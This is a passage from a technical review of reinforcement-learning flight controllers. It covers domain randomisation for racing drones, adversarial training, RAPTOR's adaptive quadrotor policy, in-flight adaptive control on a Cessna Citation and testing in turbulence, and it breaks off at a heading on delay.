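| General | 5.4% | 1.2% | 31 (3-inch), 46 (5-inch) |
| 3-inch, 30% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 37 |
| 3-inch, 20% | 0.0% | 100% | 35–36 |
| 3-inch, 10% | 0.3% | 100% | 38–39 |
| 3-inch, 0% | 0.6% | 100% | 5–7 |
| 5-inch, 30% | 100% | 0.1% | 41–42 |
| 5-inch, 20% | 100% | 0.3% | 48–49 |
| 5-inch, 10% | 100% | 1.5% | 46–47 |
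| 5-inch, 0% | 100% | 2.0% | 8–13 |

Even with 30% randomisation, a policy trained for one drone could not fly the other. Ferede and colleagues attribute this to parameter ranges that did not overlap. The thrust ranges were close, with the smaller drone's ending at 18.6 and the larger drone's starting at 19.0. The pitch ranges were much further apart. For the first rotor, the smaller drone's range ended at 282 and the larger drone's started at 401.

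In real flights, the 5-inch policy trained without randomisation failed on its own drone, as the 3-inch policy described earlier had. Varying the parameters by 10% was enough for consistent laps and gave the highest reward on both drones. Wider ranges made the policies more cautious. On the larger drone, average speed fell from about 8.7 m/s with 10% randomisation to 7.0 m/s with 30%. Even so, the 20% policy passed more gates than the 10% policy on that drone, because the reward did not match lap time exactly.

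The general policy passed as many gates as the 10% specialist on the larger drone, but 20% fewer on the smaller one. On the smaller drone it passed 31 gates, compared with 42 in simulations of the same flights. This was the largest drop from simulation to reality among the policies that could fly the course.

This may be because few vehicles drawn from the general training range resembled the smaller drone. The drone's maximum motor speed, 4,888 radians per second, is near the top of a range from 3,000 to 5,000, while its pitch parameters are near the bottom of theirs. Only about one training episode in a hundred would have had both a maximum motor speed in the top tenth and a pitch parameter in the bottom tenth.

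The smaller drone's roll parameters were an even worse fit. In training, each rotor's value could differ by up to 50 from a value shared by all four, so no two rotors could differ by more than 100. On the real drone, the third rotor measured 650 and the fourth 479, a difference of 171. Both values were within the broad range of 200 to 800, but training never produced that pair. The general policy still flew the drone, a small success outside the joint training range. The experiment cannot separate three possible causes of the higher crash rate and missed gates: this mismatch, the scarcity of similar drones in training, and the drone's weaker thrust.

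The general policy is still not evidence that a policy can fly any quadrotor. Ferede and colleagues set its ranges after measuring both test drones, and they do not list wind, sensor error or control delay among the parameters they varied. The real flights also used only one trained network per setting, so the settings might rank differently after another training run. The failure without randomisation is more convincing because it happened on both drones in all six flights.

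### Randomising the course

A policy can depend just as heavily on the course it trained on. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a policy trained on a single figure-eight track after adding one gate directly on the path it already flew. The drone did not need to change course, but it lost stability after clearing the new gate and crashed. Another policy, trained on a track whose first turn went right, turned right on a new track where that was the wrong way.

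The added gate changed the policy's observations, which include the positions of the next two gates. Green and colleagues conclude that policies trained on one track in effect memorise one trajectory and its accompanying observations. This resembles the handover failures of simulated walking robots described earlier, except that the drone's motion was familiar and the description of the task was new.

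Their remedy was to train on many tracks, and the way they generated the tracks turned out to matter a great deal. Placing gates at random produces many courses that no drone could fly. Instead, their generator picks random points in the flying space, draws a smooth closed curve through them, and places gates at equal distances along the curve, facing along it. It rejects any track with gates too close together or too near the walls. Every accepted track therefore has at least one smooth path through all the gates. When Green and colleagues replaced this generator with random gate placement, the best score for unseen tracks fell by half, from 0.165 to 0.081. (The score combines success and speed: a track counts as zero if the policy fails, and otherwise as one divided by its fastest lap time in seconds.)

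Training ran on 96 tracks at once. Showing the tracks one after another works badly: when Green and colleagues trained a policy on four tracks in turn, its success on each earlier track fell to zero as soon as the next one began. In the main method, the software replaces a track once the policy has stopped improving on it. One version calculates the rank correlation ρ between time and the last 600 returns on that track, then replaces the track with probability

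p = 1 / (1 + 1000ρ²).

If returns are flat, the correlation ρ is near zero and a track is almost certain to be replaced. At ρ = 0.1, the probability of replacement is only 9%. This rule improved the score by about 10% compared with keeping the same tracks throughout, while replacing tracks at random lowered it by 3%. A mild penalty on large network weights seems to have helped more. With track replacement, the score was about 0.111 without the penalty and 0.165 with it, an increase of nearly 50% if nothing else differed between the runs. A penalty ten times as strong hurt performance.

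Green and colleagues tested the finished policy in simulation on 40 tracks not used in training, with 25 attempts at each. It succeeded in 69.8% of attempts, compared with 2.4% for an earlier method that also varied the track during training and 0% for policies trained on a single track. A version that steered from simulated camera images and a few motion measurements succeeded in 60.8%.

The new method's combined score was 7.4 times better than the earlier one's, a much smaller ratio than the success rates suggest. The score averages only over successful attempts, so it probably overstates the performance of a method that only occasionally completes a track.

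Of the 40 "unseen" tracks, 31 came from the same generator as the training tracks, so most of the test was more familiar than that word implies. People designed the other nine. A policy that completed 90% of attempts on the generated tracks and none on the others would also score about 70%. The actual policy was better than that, because it completed four human-designed tracks in simulation and then on a real drone. Green and colleagues say they have not yet tested other families of tracks, moving gates or new obstacles.

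In the real flights, the drone flew all four tracks without crashing, and its laps took on average 6.6% longer than in simulation. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, and the policy commanded only total thrust and body rates, while a conventional inner loop controlled the motors. These flights therefore support generalisation across courses on one well-measured vehicle, but they provide little evidence about unfamiliar vehicles or weather.

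In simulation, the policy trained on many tracks also took about 38% less time per lap than the earlier method on the three tracks the earlier method could complete, but 9% to 37% longer than policies specialised for each track. On one difficult track, it took 5.42 seconds, about the same as two model predictive controllers that had to be tuned for that track (5.38 and 5.67 seconds).

### Training against an adversary

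Random draws rarely reach the corners of a range, and an adversary can look for them deliberately. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* describes such a method for a 4.9 kg model aircraft, tested only in simulation. A second neural network, the adversary, alters six aerodynamic coefficients while the policy tries to follow a path. The adversary observes the tracking error and earns exactly the reward that the policy loses. Training alternates between them, so the objective changes from an average to a worst case:

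max_μ min_η E[return of μ when η disturbs the aircraft]

Here μ is the control policy and η is the adversary. Without limits, the adversary could make the aircraft unflyable, so the study uses flight data to limit the size of each disturbance and how fast it can change. In an example flight, the adversary mostly kept the disturbances at those limits. The designer therefore still has to choose the limits, and the outermost values matter more with an adversary than with random draws.

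The researchers trained four policies for each combination of method and training length. To be fair to both methods, they tested the policies against a separate adversary, which had trained against a classical controller. Each policy flew 1,000 simulated trials.

| Disturbances in training | Training iterations | Average path error | Average of the largest error in each trial |
|---|---|---|---|
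| Random | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversarial | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversarial | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

With enough training, the adversary helped most with large errors. Each of the four adversarially trained policies had a lower average maximum error than any of the eight trained with random disturbances. Their maximum errors rarely exceeded 15 metres, while those of the other policies occasionally reached 25. After 100 iterations, however, adversarial training gave the worst results in the table, probably because the policy had to cope with the adversary before it had learned to fly well. Each iteration also needs a second round of simulation to train the adversary. The policies trained with random disturbances would probably not have matched the adversarially trained ones if given this extra simulation, since they got slightly worse between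 100 and 500 iterations.

This comparison used adversarial disturbances within the same bounds as in training. It shows better worst-case behaviour within those bounds but did not test wider ones. It also does not show whether the adversarially trained policies would do better in ordinary conditions.

A policy trained against an adversary for longer, 1,000 iterations, had an average path error of 2.29 metres under random disturbances and 2.77 metres under adversarial ones. The classical controller, which switched between designs for different turns and climbs, had errors of 4.98 and 5.96 metres. No policy was trained with random disturbances for 1,000 iterations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the adversary. According to the paper, different tuning could also change the outcome.

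### Setting the range, and what it costs

For a single known vehicle, the racing results support training on a narrow range centred on measured values. Ferede and colleagues needed only 10% variation to get from failure to reliable laps. That figure probably reflects how accurately they had measured their drones, so it is a poor rule for other aircraft. The uncertainty of each measurement is a better starting point, because a parameter known to within 5% needs less variation than a guessed one. For parameters that change in service, such as battery voltage, the training range needs to cover at least the values they will take.

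A policy for several vehicles needs a training range that contains all of them, preferably away from the edges. The case of the 3-inch drone suggests checking the parameters jointly before training, for example by estimating how many training episodes will resemble each vehicle the policy has to fly. If only a few hundred out of 83,000 resemble one vehicle, the designer can sample that part of the range more often.

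Drawing each parameter independently also wastes training on vehicles that nobody could build, such as a tiny drone with the inertia of a large one. The track generator doubled the score by keeping to courses that a drone could fly, and the same idea should help with vehicles, although this extrapolates from tracks to airframes. A simulator could draw a size first and then derive plausible values for mass, inertia and motor strength from it. A real vehicle might break the assumed relation, as the smaller drone's uneven rotors did, but adding some independent variation to the derived values would guard against this.

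Important corners of the parameter range need deliberate sampling. In the ten-parameter example, reserving a tenth of the 83,000 episodes for the 1,024 corners would give each corner about eight episodes, whereas random sampling would almost certainly miss any given corner. Eight episodes are too few to learn a separate skill, but enough to reveal a corner where the policy always crashes. An adversary can instead concentrate training on the most harmful corners, but this requires more simulation and makes training less stable. Both methods make rare conditions more common in training than in service, so the policy may fly more cautiously in ordinary conditions.

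How much speed a policy loses by training on a wide range of vehicles or courses depends on how much they differ. The general racing policy passed a fifth fewer gates on one drone and almost as many on the other. The policy for many tracks had lap times 9% longer on one track and 37% longer on another. Flying 10% slower may be acceptable for a delivery drone if its controller can then tolerate an unmeasured change in the motors, but a racing drone that much slower would lose.

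Designers can recover some of that speed by specialising a general policy later. Green and colleagues continued training their general policy on one track at a time. It needed on average 23% of the iterations required to train a new single-track policy, and its laps were faster. This further training may make the policy worse on other tracks, as happened with the policy trained on four tracks in turn. An operator who needs both speed and variety might therefore keep the general policy and store a specialised copy for each regular course.

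## Letting the controller adapt during flight

Storing a specialised policy for each regular course helps when the operator knows beforehand which policy a flight will need. When something changes unexpectedly during the flight, such as a battery sagging early or a propeller chipping, the controller has to infer the change from how the aircraft responds to its commands.

One way to let a controller adapt during flight is to keep its network's weights fixed and give the network a memory that carries information from one control step to the next. Researchers call this in-context adaptation and have tested it mostly on small drones. The other way is to have the software keep revising the control law during the flight, which one group has tried on a business jet.

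### What a controller can learn from its own commands

A constructed example shows why memory might help. Suppose a level drone's rotors can lift r times its weight at full power, and the policy commands a fraction u of full thrust. The drone's upward acceleration is

a = g(ru − 1),

where g is 9.8 m/s². At half thrust, a drone with r = 2 hovers. One with r = 4 accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s², and a tenth of a second later it is climbing at about 1 m/s. A controller that remembers its commands and the drone's recent speeds can rearrange the equation to r = (1 + a/g)/u and identify the drone in about ten control steps. Motor lag and sensor noise make this slower in practice. A policy without memory receives only the climb rate at one instant, and a drone could be climbing at 1 m/s for many reasons.

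A policy that cannot distinguish between drones also has to act conservatively. *RAPTOR* points out that such a policy learns to take the action that would save a weak drone, even when it is flying a strong one.

### One network for many quadrotors

*RAPTOR* trains its policy in four steps:

1. The software samples 1,000 quadrotors. It draws a thrust-to-weight ratio between 1.5 and 5 and a mass between 20 g and 5 kg, then derives the arm length and inertia from them with some variation. It therefore avoids the unbuildable combinations that independent draws produce.
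2. SAC trains a separate policy, called a teacher, for each quadrotor. The teacher has to bring its drone to a target position from a random start, with tilts of up to 90°, or follow a slow random path. It receives the true motor speeds and any outside force on the drone, which most real drones cannot measure.
3. A single new network, the student, flies all 1,000 simulated quadrotors in episodes of five seconds. It receives neither the quadrotor's parameters nor the motor speeds.
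4. At each time step, the software computes what that quadrotor's teacher would have commanded in the same situation, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference.

Steps 3 and 4, which together make up the distillation, repeat 1,000 times. The quantity that the student minimises is

L(θ) = E‖π*_ξ(sₜ) − π_θ(o₀, …, oₜ, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁)‖²,

where π*_ξ is the teacher for quadrotor ξ, sₜ is the true state, π_θ is the student, and the o's and a's are its observations and commands so far. Two quadrotors can produce the same observation while their teachers give different commands. The student can match both teachers only by using the history, so it has to learn to identify the quadrotor, although the training objective never mentions identification.

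After a short warm-up, the student does all the flying, so it gets corrections in the states its own mistakes lead to. This should reduce the compounding errors described earlier.

Training the teachers took about 34 hours on a laptop, and distillation took another 1.9 hours. All 1,000 teachers learned to fly well on the first run, which is unusual. The researchers attribute this to large teacher networks, a carefully tuned reward and SAC, which they found more reliable than PPO.

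The student has only 2,084 weights. Its memory is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a layer that learns how much of its stored information to keep at each step. In flight the weights stay fixed, and only the 16 numbers in the memory change.

The researchers fitted a linear formula to see whether those 16 numbers contain the thrust-to-weight ratio. The formula explained about 95% of the variation in the ratio, with a typical error of about 0.2. Its estimate was roughly right early in a flight and then improved. The test used new simulated flights, but of the same 1,000 quadrotors used in training. The result shows that the information is in the memory, but a separate test would be needed to show that the commands depend on it.

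The paper claims that the policy adapts "within milliseconds". Tens or hundreds of milliseconds seems more plausible, because the simulated motors needed at least 30 milliseconds to complete most of a commanded change.

### How far beyond its training RAPTOR flew

The researchers put the same network on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg, with several kinds of motor, propeller and flight-control software. On a figure-eight with 5.5-second laps, the average (root-mean-square) error ranged from 17 to 29 cm. On the 35 g Crazyflie, the error was 19 cm, compared with 17 cm for a policy trained for that drone alone. Ignoring height, the errors were 19 and 15 cm. Using one policy for every drone therefore increased the error only slightly in this test.

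Several tests went beyond the training conditions:

| Condition | In training | In the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | Rigid | Flexible (real drone) | Followed the figure-eight |
| Propellers | Same thrust curve on all four rotors | One, two or three replaced with another type (real drone) | Stable, and followed trajectories |
| Speed relative to a fixed target | Episode ended above 2 m/s | Policy switched on at 4.5 m/s (real drone) | Recovered |
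| Length of flight | 5 seconds | Several minutes, until the battery ran out (real drones) | No decline noticed |
| Thrust-to-weight ratio | 1.5 to 5 | About 12 (simulation) | Stable, but with a large height error |

The policy coped with several disturbances besides the hard hit from below described earlier. When the researchers rested a tool on top of a flying drone, the drone soon returned to its target height. The policy also recovered when two small drones accidentally flew beneath a hovering 801 g drone. Outdoors, a larger drone, the x500, showed no sign of instability while flying at ground speeds of up to 10 m/s in a wind of about 7 m/s.

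The test with the very powerful drone is the most informative of these. The policy stayed stable at more than twice the highest thrust-to-weight ratio it had trained on, but it did not hold its height accurately. When the researchers capped the drone's ratio at 5 in the same simulator, tracking became excellent, so the excess thrust, rather than some other feature of the simulator, seems to have caused the height error.

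It is less clear how unfamiliar the real drones were. The paper describes nine of the ten as within the training range, but it gives a thrust-to-weight ratio for only four, all between 1.75 and 3.9. The x500 also hovered while carrying 1.2 kg of water bottles, which brought its total mass to 2.4 kg. If its listed ratio of 3.2 applies to the empty drone, the load reduced the ratio to about 1.6, just inside the training range.

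For a given mass, the test drones varied about three times as much in size as the training drones. This probably mattered little, because a drone's response depends mainly on its ratios of thrust to weight and torque to inertia, and a drone with unusual proportions can still have ordinary values of both.

The disturbance tests were demonstrations, many of them recorded on video, so they do not give a failure rate. The paper also reports that some of the small drones bobbed up and down, apparently because their velocity measurements arrived late. The researchers reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying velocity measurements by 10 to 30 milliseconds. The policy relies heavily on changes in velocity to identify the drone, and a late measurement makes each command appear to act later than it did.

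Blending accelerometer data into the velocity estimate greatly reduced the bobbing. Flying those drones "zero-shot" therefore required no further training of the network, only some work on the surrounding software.

Five of the small drones also overshot when pushed to higher speeds. At least two of them stayed stable, but their figure-eights became barely recognisable. The researchers suspect the main reason is that the policy receives no information about the path ahead. To avoid crashes, they did not push the larger drones to their limits.

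### Does memory help?

Two racing studies seem to contradict RAPTOR. Ferede and colleagues found no clear benefit from giving their policy up to 0.3 seconds of past states or commands. Green and colleagues tried a recurrent network with long short-term memory (LSTM), an older relative of the GRU, and its best combined score on unseen tracks was 13.4% lower than that of a non-recurrent network. The LSTM network took longer to train and completed fewer attempts, although its successful laps were about as fast.

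The three studies asked memory to do different things:

| | RAPTOR | Ferede and colleagues | Green and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hold a position or follow a path | Race on one course | Race on many courses |
| Main thing that varied | The quadrotor | The quadrotor | The course |
| Commands | Individual motors | Individual motors | Total thrust and body rates |
| Memory | GRU | One to three past states or commands | LSTM |
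| Training of the policy with memory | Copying 1,000 teachers | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |

The result from Green and colleagues is easier to explain. They suggest that the current observation, which included the next two gates, already contained nearly everything the policy needed. If so, memory would have made training harder while adding little useful information.

Ferede and colleagues varied the drone itself, so their policy had something to identify, though less than RAPTOR's. The thrust-to-weight ratio varied by a factor of about three in both studies. The strength of the pitch and roll controls varied by a factor of about four in their racing study, while the corresponding ratio in RAPTOR varied by a factor of 30. The racing policy also received the motor speeds, which RAPTOR's student has to infer from its earlier commands.

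Small errors mattered more in RAPTOR's task than in racing. RAPTOR's reward falls with every centimetre between the drone and its target. A policy without information about how much thrust a drone needs to hover will tend to hold it slightly too high or too low, which reduces the reward the whole time. In a race, flying 10 cm low through a gate 1.5 metres wide makes almost no difference.

These differences probably don't explain everything, because knowing the vehicle would have been useful in the race too. In simulation, policies trained on the exact model of one drone earned 21% more reward than the general policy on the 3-inch drone and 29% more on the 5-inch one. Giving the general policy the true parameters could in principle have closed much of that gap, but when Ferede and colleagues did so, it did not clearly improve. Part of the gap may exist because each specialist trained on only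 one drone, but the general policy seems not to have learned to use the parameters. The researchers suggest longer training, more tuning or a different way of presenting the parameters.

RAPTOR reports a similar problem. An initial attempt to train one recurrent policy on many quadrotors by reinforcement learning alone showed no sign of converging. The recurrent policy worked when it was trained as a student to copy several teachers, each trained on a single quadrotor. A teacher supplies the right command at every step, whereas a reward only measures how well a whole series of commands turned out.

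The most likely explanation is therefore that memory helps when vehicles differ widely in ways a single observation doesn't reveal, and when training directly teaches the network to use its history. This is still an inference, because none of the three papers reports distilling RAPTOR's teachers into a student without memory or training a racing policy by distillation, which would be the best tests of it.

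Adaptive controllers can also perform poorly on new vehicles. *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared its own policy with Extreme Adaptation, an earlier adaptive controller, on drones with four different arm lengths. On a butterfly-shaped path, the earlier controller's errors were 9 to 18 times as large as the new policy's. They also exceeded the errors of model predictive control using a nominal model of the drone. The new policy's developers made the comparison, and they may not have tuned the earlier controller to perform at its best.

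### Relearning the control law in flight

Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, report using incremental approximate dynamic programming (iADP) to control a Cessna Citation II. The method is a form of reinforcement learning because it estimates future penalties and chooses commands that reduce them, but it has no deep neural network and no policy trained beforehand in a simulator. At the start of each trial, the software discards everything it learned in the previous one.

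The method first learns how the aircraft responds. A thousand times a second, it updates a simple linear model of how the aircraft's motion changes from one instant to the next:

Δxₜ₊₁ ≈ F Δxₜ + G Δδₜ

Here Δx is the latest change in the measured motion, such as pitch rate and angle of attack, and Δδ is the latest change in the control-surface position. F describes how the motion continues on its own, and G describes how strongly the surface affects it. The software compares each prediction with the next measurement and corrects F and G, giving recent data more weight.

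The software then estimates the penalty for future errors. The penalty at each step combines the squared tracking error, weighted by Q, with the squared control deflection, weighted by R. The total future penalty is assumed to have the form xᵀPx, and the software fits the matrix P to flight data.

Finally, it calculates the change in control-surface position that minimises the expected cost. In a simplified version with one state, x, measured from its target, and one control surface, the change is

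Δδ = −[Rδ + γGP(x + FΔx)] / (R + γG²P),

where δ is the current surface position and γ discounts future costs. The controller makes this change and repeats the process. F, G and P are what it learns in flight. Konatala and colleagues chose iADP partly because it has few parameters and engineers can interpret them.

The method is called model-free, but engineers used a detailed simulation of the same aircraft to tune Q, R, γ and the rate at which old data lose weight. In the simulation, tracking also got worse at lower airspeeds, so they made Q vary with dynamic pressure (the pressure of the oncoming air). This is a limited form of the gain scheduling that the method might have avoided.

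Neural networks can also learn in flight, at least in principle. *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* describes a neural network controller that learns this way without offline training, but tests it on a simulated Citation II.

### The Citation flights

The aircraft is a research jet with an experimental fly-by-wire system. Software, not a pilot, generated target pitch or roll rates, and the controller had to follow them at roughly 100 m/s and altitudes between 2,000 and 3,650 metres. It controlled only pitch or only roll in each trial, while the other control surfaces stayed at their trimmed positions. It did not have to hold an attitude or a flight path.

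In the early trials, learning and control were separate. In the first successful pitch trial, the elevator made preset alternating movements for 20 seconds while the software learned the model. For the next 40 seconds, the controller flew the aircraft and gathered data, updating P during the last five seconds. The software then fixed the control law and tested it for another 40 seconds. In later trials, after 20 to 25 seconds of preset movements, the controller kept learning for the rest of the trial.

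Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, list 36 trials from November 2022 to December 2023. They can be grouped as follows:

| Type of trial | Trials | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Learn first, then fix the control law | 10 | 5 |
| Same aircraft configuration throughout, mostly with continuous learning | 20 | 0 |
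| Landing gear lowered and raised during the trial | 1 | 0 |
| Flaps extended to 15° and retracted during the trial | 3 | 0 |
| Flaps extended to 15°, then 40°, and retracted during the trial | 2 | 2 |

These counts probably overstate how well the controller performed, because the list marks two early pitch trials as successes even though the response oscillated. The later results are still a clear improvement, since the controller repeatedly followed pitch and roll commands once it learned continuously.

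In two of the early pitch failures, the estimated model parameters were inverted. According to the equation for Δδ, if the estimate of G has the wrong sign, the part of the command that should correct the error also reverses, and the elevator pushes the aircraft further from its target. The list of trials records inverted controller commands in one of these flights.

The roll failures had a different cause, which *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail. The preset aileron movements rolled the aircraft more to one side than the other, so it drifted away from level flight before the controller had finished learning. The team switched to a symmetrical pair of movements and shortened the learning phases. This kept the aircraft level at first, but the software now fixed the control law before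 its parameters had settled, and the aircraft again left level flight. Roll control worked only once the controller learned continuously.

The tests with flaps and landing gear were meant to show that the controller could adapt. In the first set, the pilots changed the configuration and trimmed the aircraft before switching the controller on, so it learned each configuration from scratch. It followed roll commands with the gear down and with the flaps at 15° and 40°, though it oscillated slightly at 40°. P differed most between flaps retracted and flaps at 40°, which suggests that the controller had learned a different control law. The estimates of G varied so much that they were hard to compare, which is a concern because the sign of G matters so much.

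Changing the flaps during a trial was a stricter test. When the pilots extended them to 15° and retracted them 40 seconds later, tracking hardly changed. Both sequences that continued to 40° failed. Konatala and colleagues nevertheless list adaptability to aircraft configuration as a requirement they had checked, and discuss one of the successful 15° trials in detail. The flights are evidence that the controller can adapt to a moderate change during flight, but they do not show that it can handle a large one.

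### What adaptation costs

A controller needs time to identify the aircraft. RAPTOR's policy starts flying immediately and refines its commands as its memory fills. The Citation controller spent its first 20 to 25 seconds making preset movements without correcting errors, while the aircraft covered about 2 km. That delay would be acceptable after a planned change at a safe altitude, but perhaps not after a sudden failure. A controller that was already learning would not need another preset phase, and the successful 15° flap changes are the best evidence for this.

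The aircraft also has to move enough for the software to learn from it. In steady flight with still controls, measurements say nothing about how strongly a control surface acts. The Citation controller is especially exposed to this because it discounts old data quickly. The nominal setting for pitch multiplies the weight of past data by 0.99593 at each update. At a thousand updates a second, a measurement one second old has a weight of

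0.99593¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.017,

or less than 2% of its original value. The controller therefore adds a small, continuous wave to its commands to keep the estimates current. On an aircraft in service, that would mean some extra actuator wear and perhaps a less comfortable ride. RAPTOR's policy has no such added signal, and learns from the corrections it makes anyway. In a calm hover it may therefore have little information about a weakness that only shows in a hard turn.

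Adaptation can also go wrong when every component is working. If the target suddenly starts to move, its motion relative to the drone looks as if the drone had impossibly strong motors, and RAPTOR could adapt incorrectly. The researchers therefore included moving targets in training, but almost no sudden jumps. The damage such an error can do differs between the two methods. The 16 numbers in RAPTOR's memory always stay between −1 and 1, and resetting them to zero restores the starting condition. The Citation controller's learned parameters have no comparable built-in limits, and an error in them changes the control law directly.

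The hardest drawback to reduce is that the controller's behaviour can change after approval. Testers can examine the same weights that will fly in RAPTOR's policy, although they have to try many flight histories as well as many momentary states. For iADP, they can examine the learning procedure, but the control law in use ten minutes into a flight depends on the data from that flight. Konatala and colleagues write that theory is of little help with stability margins for adaptive controllers, and that the US aviation authority has certified no adaptive flight control system for use in the national airspace. Their own tests did not cover turbulence, engine failure or handling qualities.

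Freezing the control law after a learning phase would let engineers inspect it before relying on it. In the Citation trials, however, this approach failed five times out of ten, and in one roll trial it froze parameters before they had finished converging.

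## Testing in unseen wind, turbulence and delay

When a policy's weights stay fixed, testers can take the exact network that will go into service and fly it in conditions it never trained on. They can do this thousands of times in simulation, then a few times in a wind tunnel or outdoors.

### The test procedure

A condition sweep works as follows:

1. Hold the policy fixed. Nobody retrains or retunes it between tests, and if it has memory, the software clears that memory before each run.
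2. Vary one condition at a time, such as delay, from well inside the training range to well past its limit.
3. Vary conditions together, including pairs in which neither change causes trouble alone.
4. Record the worst runs as well as the average, and measure oscillation separately from tracking error.
5. Fly a tuned classical controller through the same runs.
6. Repeat everything with several policies trained from different random seeds.

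The policy has to stay fixed because any adjustment after a failure turns the failed condition into a training condition.

Varying one condition at a time shows where the policy's tolerance ends and whether performance then declines gradually or suddenly, but it cannot find limits that depend on two conditions at once. For example, the pitch loop calculated earlier for the smaller drone stays stable if the controls become 50% stronger or if the delay grows by 20 milliseconds, but becomes unstable if both happen. The stronger controls raise the loop's gain, which reduces the extra delay it can tolerate from 34 milliseconds to about 13.

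Testing five conditions at five levels each takes 250 tests if the conditions are varied in pairs and 3,125 if all five are varied together. With 100 gust patterns per test, five policies and 15 seconds per run, the pairs need about 520 hours of simulated flight and the full set about 6,500. The desktop computer on which Bøhn and colleagues trained their Skywalker policy would take roughly four days to simulate the pairs and seven weeks to simulate the full set. Testing in pairs is therefore practical in simulation, and real flights can check the worst combinations.

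Tracking error alone does not always reveal an oscillation. Wada, Araujo-Estrada and Windsor (2021), in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Pitch Control under Delay Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated controller whose average tracking error was about the same at wind speeds of 10 and 20 m/s, although the aircraft settled slightly off target at 10 m/s and oscillated at 20 m/s. A score that also penalised pitch rate and elevator movement distinguished the two cases.

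Testing a classical controller alongside the learned policy helps to show whether a condition is hard for any controller or only for the policy. The classical controller's tuning should cover the test conditions, since a controller tuned in still air is a weak baseline in turbulence.

The same study shows why the choice of seed matters. Wada and colleagues trained 25 networks, five for each of five assumed delays. All the learning curves levelled off at about the same reward, but networks trained with the same delay differed in how much extra delay they could tolerate. One network trained with no delay scored higher than one trained with 100 milliseconds of delay, so anyone who had trained only those two might have concluded that training with delay was harmful.

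### Wind and turbulence

A steady wind hardly tests an attitude controller. For a given attitude and control setting, the force on an aircraft depends on its velocity through the air, u = v − w, where v is its velocity over the ground and w is the wind. Newton's second law then gives

m du/dt = F(u) + mg − m dw/dt,

where m is the mass, F is the combined force from the air and the propeller, and g is gravity. If the wind is steady and uniform, dw/dt is zero and the wind drops out of the equation. The aircraft responds to its controls exactly as in still air, and only its path over the ground differs. A policy that observes airspeed, attitude and rotation cannot detect such a wind, even if all its training took place in still air. It has to cope only with changes in the wind, meaning gusts and turbulence. Steady wind does matter to a policy that holds a position or follows a path over the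 ground, because it has to lean or steer against the wind.

In 2019, Bøhn and colleagues trained the Skywalker policy in still air, then tested it in simulated steady winds of up to 23 m/s, each with a matching level of turbulence. The strongest wind exceeded the aircraft's normal airspeed of 18 m/s, but only the turbulence affected this policy. Each wind setting had 100 scenarios, with roll and pitch targets 20° to 30° from the starting state and airspeed targets 3 to 4 m/s from it. A run succeeded if the aircraft stayed within 5° of its roll and pitch targets and within 2 m/s of its airspeed target for one second. The researchers had tuned the PID controller, used for comparison, by hand in still air.

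| Turbulence (steady wind) | Success, policy | Success, PID | Roll overshoot, policy | Roll overshoot, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0 m/s) | 100% | 98% | 21% | 4% |
| Light (7 m/s) | 100% | 99% | 28% | 6% |
| Moderate (15 m/s) | 98% | 87% | 54% | 34% |
| Severe (23 m/s) | 92% | 86% | 122% | 92% |

The policy met its roll and pitch targets in all 400 runs, and all ten of its failures were in airspeed. The PID controller also failed most often on airspeed, so some of those runs may have required more than the throttle could deliver. The policy's lead in severe turbulence is small enough to be chance, but its lead in moderate turbulence is less likely to be.

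Even in successful runs, the policy's average overshoot in roll in severe turbulence was larger than the error it had to correct. Each controller's average covers only its own successful runs, so the policy's may include some difficult runs that the PID controller failed. The results are nevertheless good evidence that a policy trained in still air can tolerate turbulence. However, they come from one simulated aircraft with the same aerodynamics as in training, so they do not show how the policy would handle turbulence combined with a modelling error.

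The team's later flights used a different policy, so they do not settle whether the 2019 result would hold on a real aircraft. Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, trained the new policy with turbulence, steady winds of up to 15 m/s and randomised aerodynamics. They flew it on a real Skywalker X8 at a Norwegian airfield over two days in September 2021. The wind averaged below 4 m/s on the first day. The second day had frequent gusts and an average wind of about 12.5 m/s, or 70% of the aircraft's cruising speed. That average was within the training range, so the flights tested whether the policy could transfer from simulation to a real aircraft in rough air, not whether it could handle unseen wind.

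The policy followed roll and pitch commands on both days. It also followed commands from a conventional guidance system that took the aircraft around a square, although it had never trained with such a system. On the windy day, the researchers compared it with the PID controller from ArduPlane, a widely used open-source autopilot. The two responded about equally well to sudden changes in target. The policy's outputs were 2% rougher in roll and 44% rougher in pitch than the PID controller's, by a measure that combines the size and frequency of output changes.

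The comparison was less controlled than one in simulation. After the PID flights, the aircraft suffered structural damage while the policy was not in control. The policy then flew it with a new wing and duct tape, which changed the control positions needed for level flight. This probably made the policy's task harder, which makes its performance more impressive as a demonstration, but the two controllers flew slightly different aircraft and met different gusts.

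In flight, the aircraft consistently settled slightly away from its target angles, which it had not done in the simulator. The policy had learned in simulation to use accumulated error to remove such offsets, but this did not carry over to the real aircraft. Bøhn and colleagues tried several changes to the training and the network, but none removed the offset completely. Shifting the targets by the estimated offset removed it, and the guidance system compensated in much the same way. The offset was therefore not dangerous in these flights, but a pilot or guidance system had to correct for it.

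More recent flights are harder to compare. The outdoor test in *RAPTOR*, for example, involved a quadrotor and came without a classical controller.

### Delay

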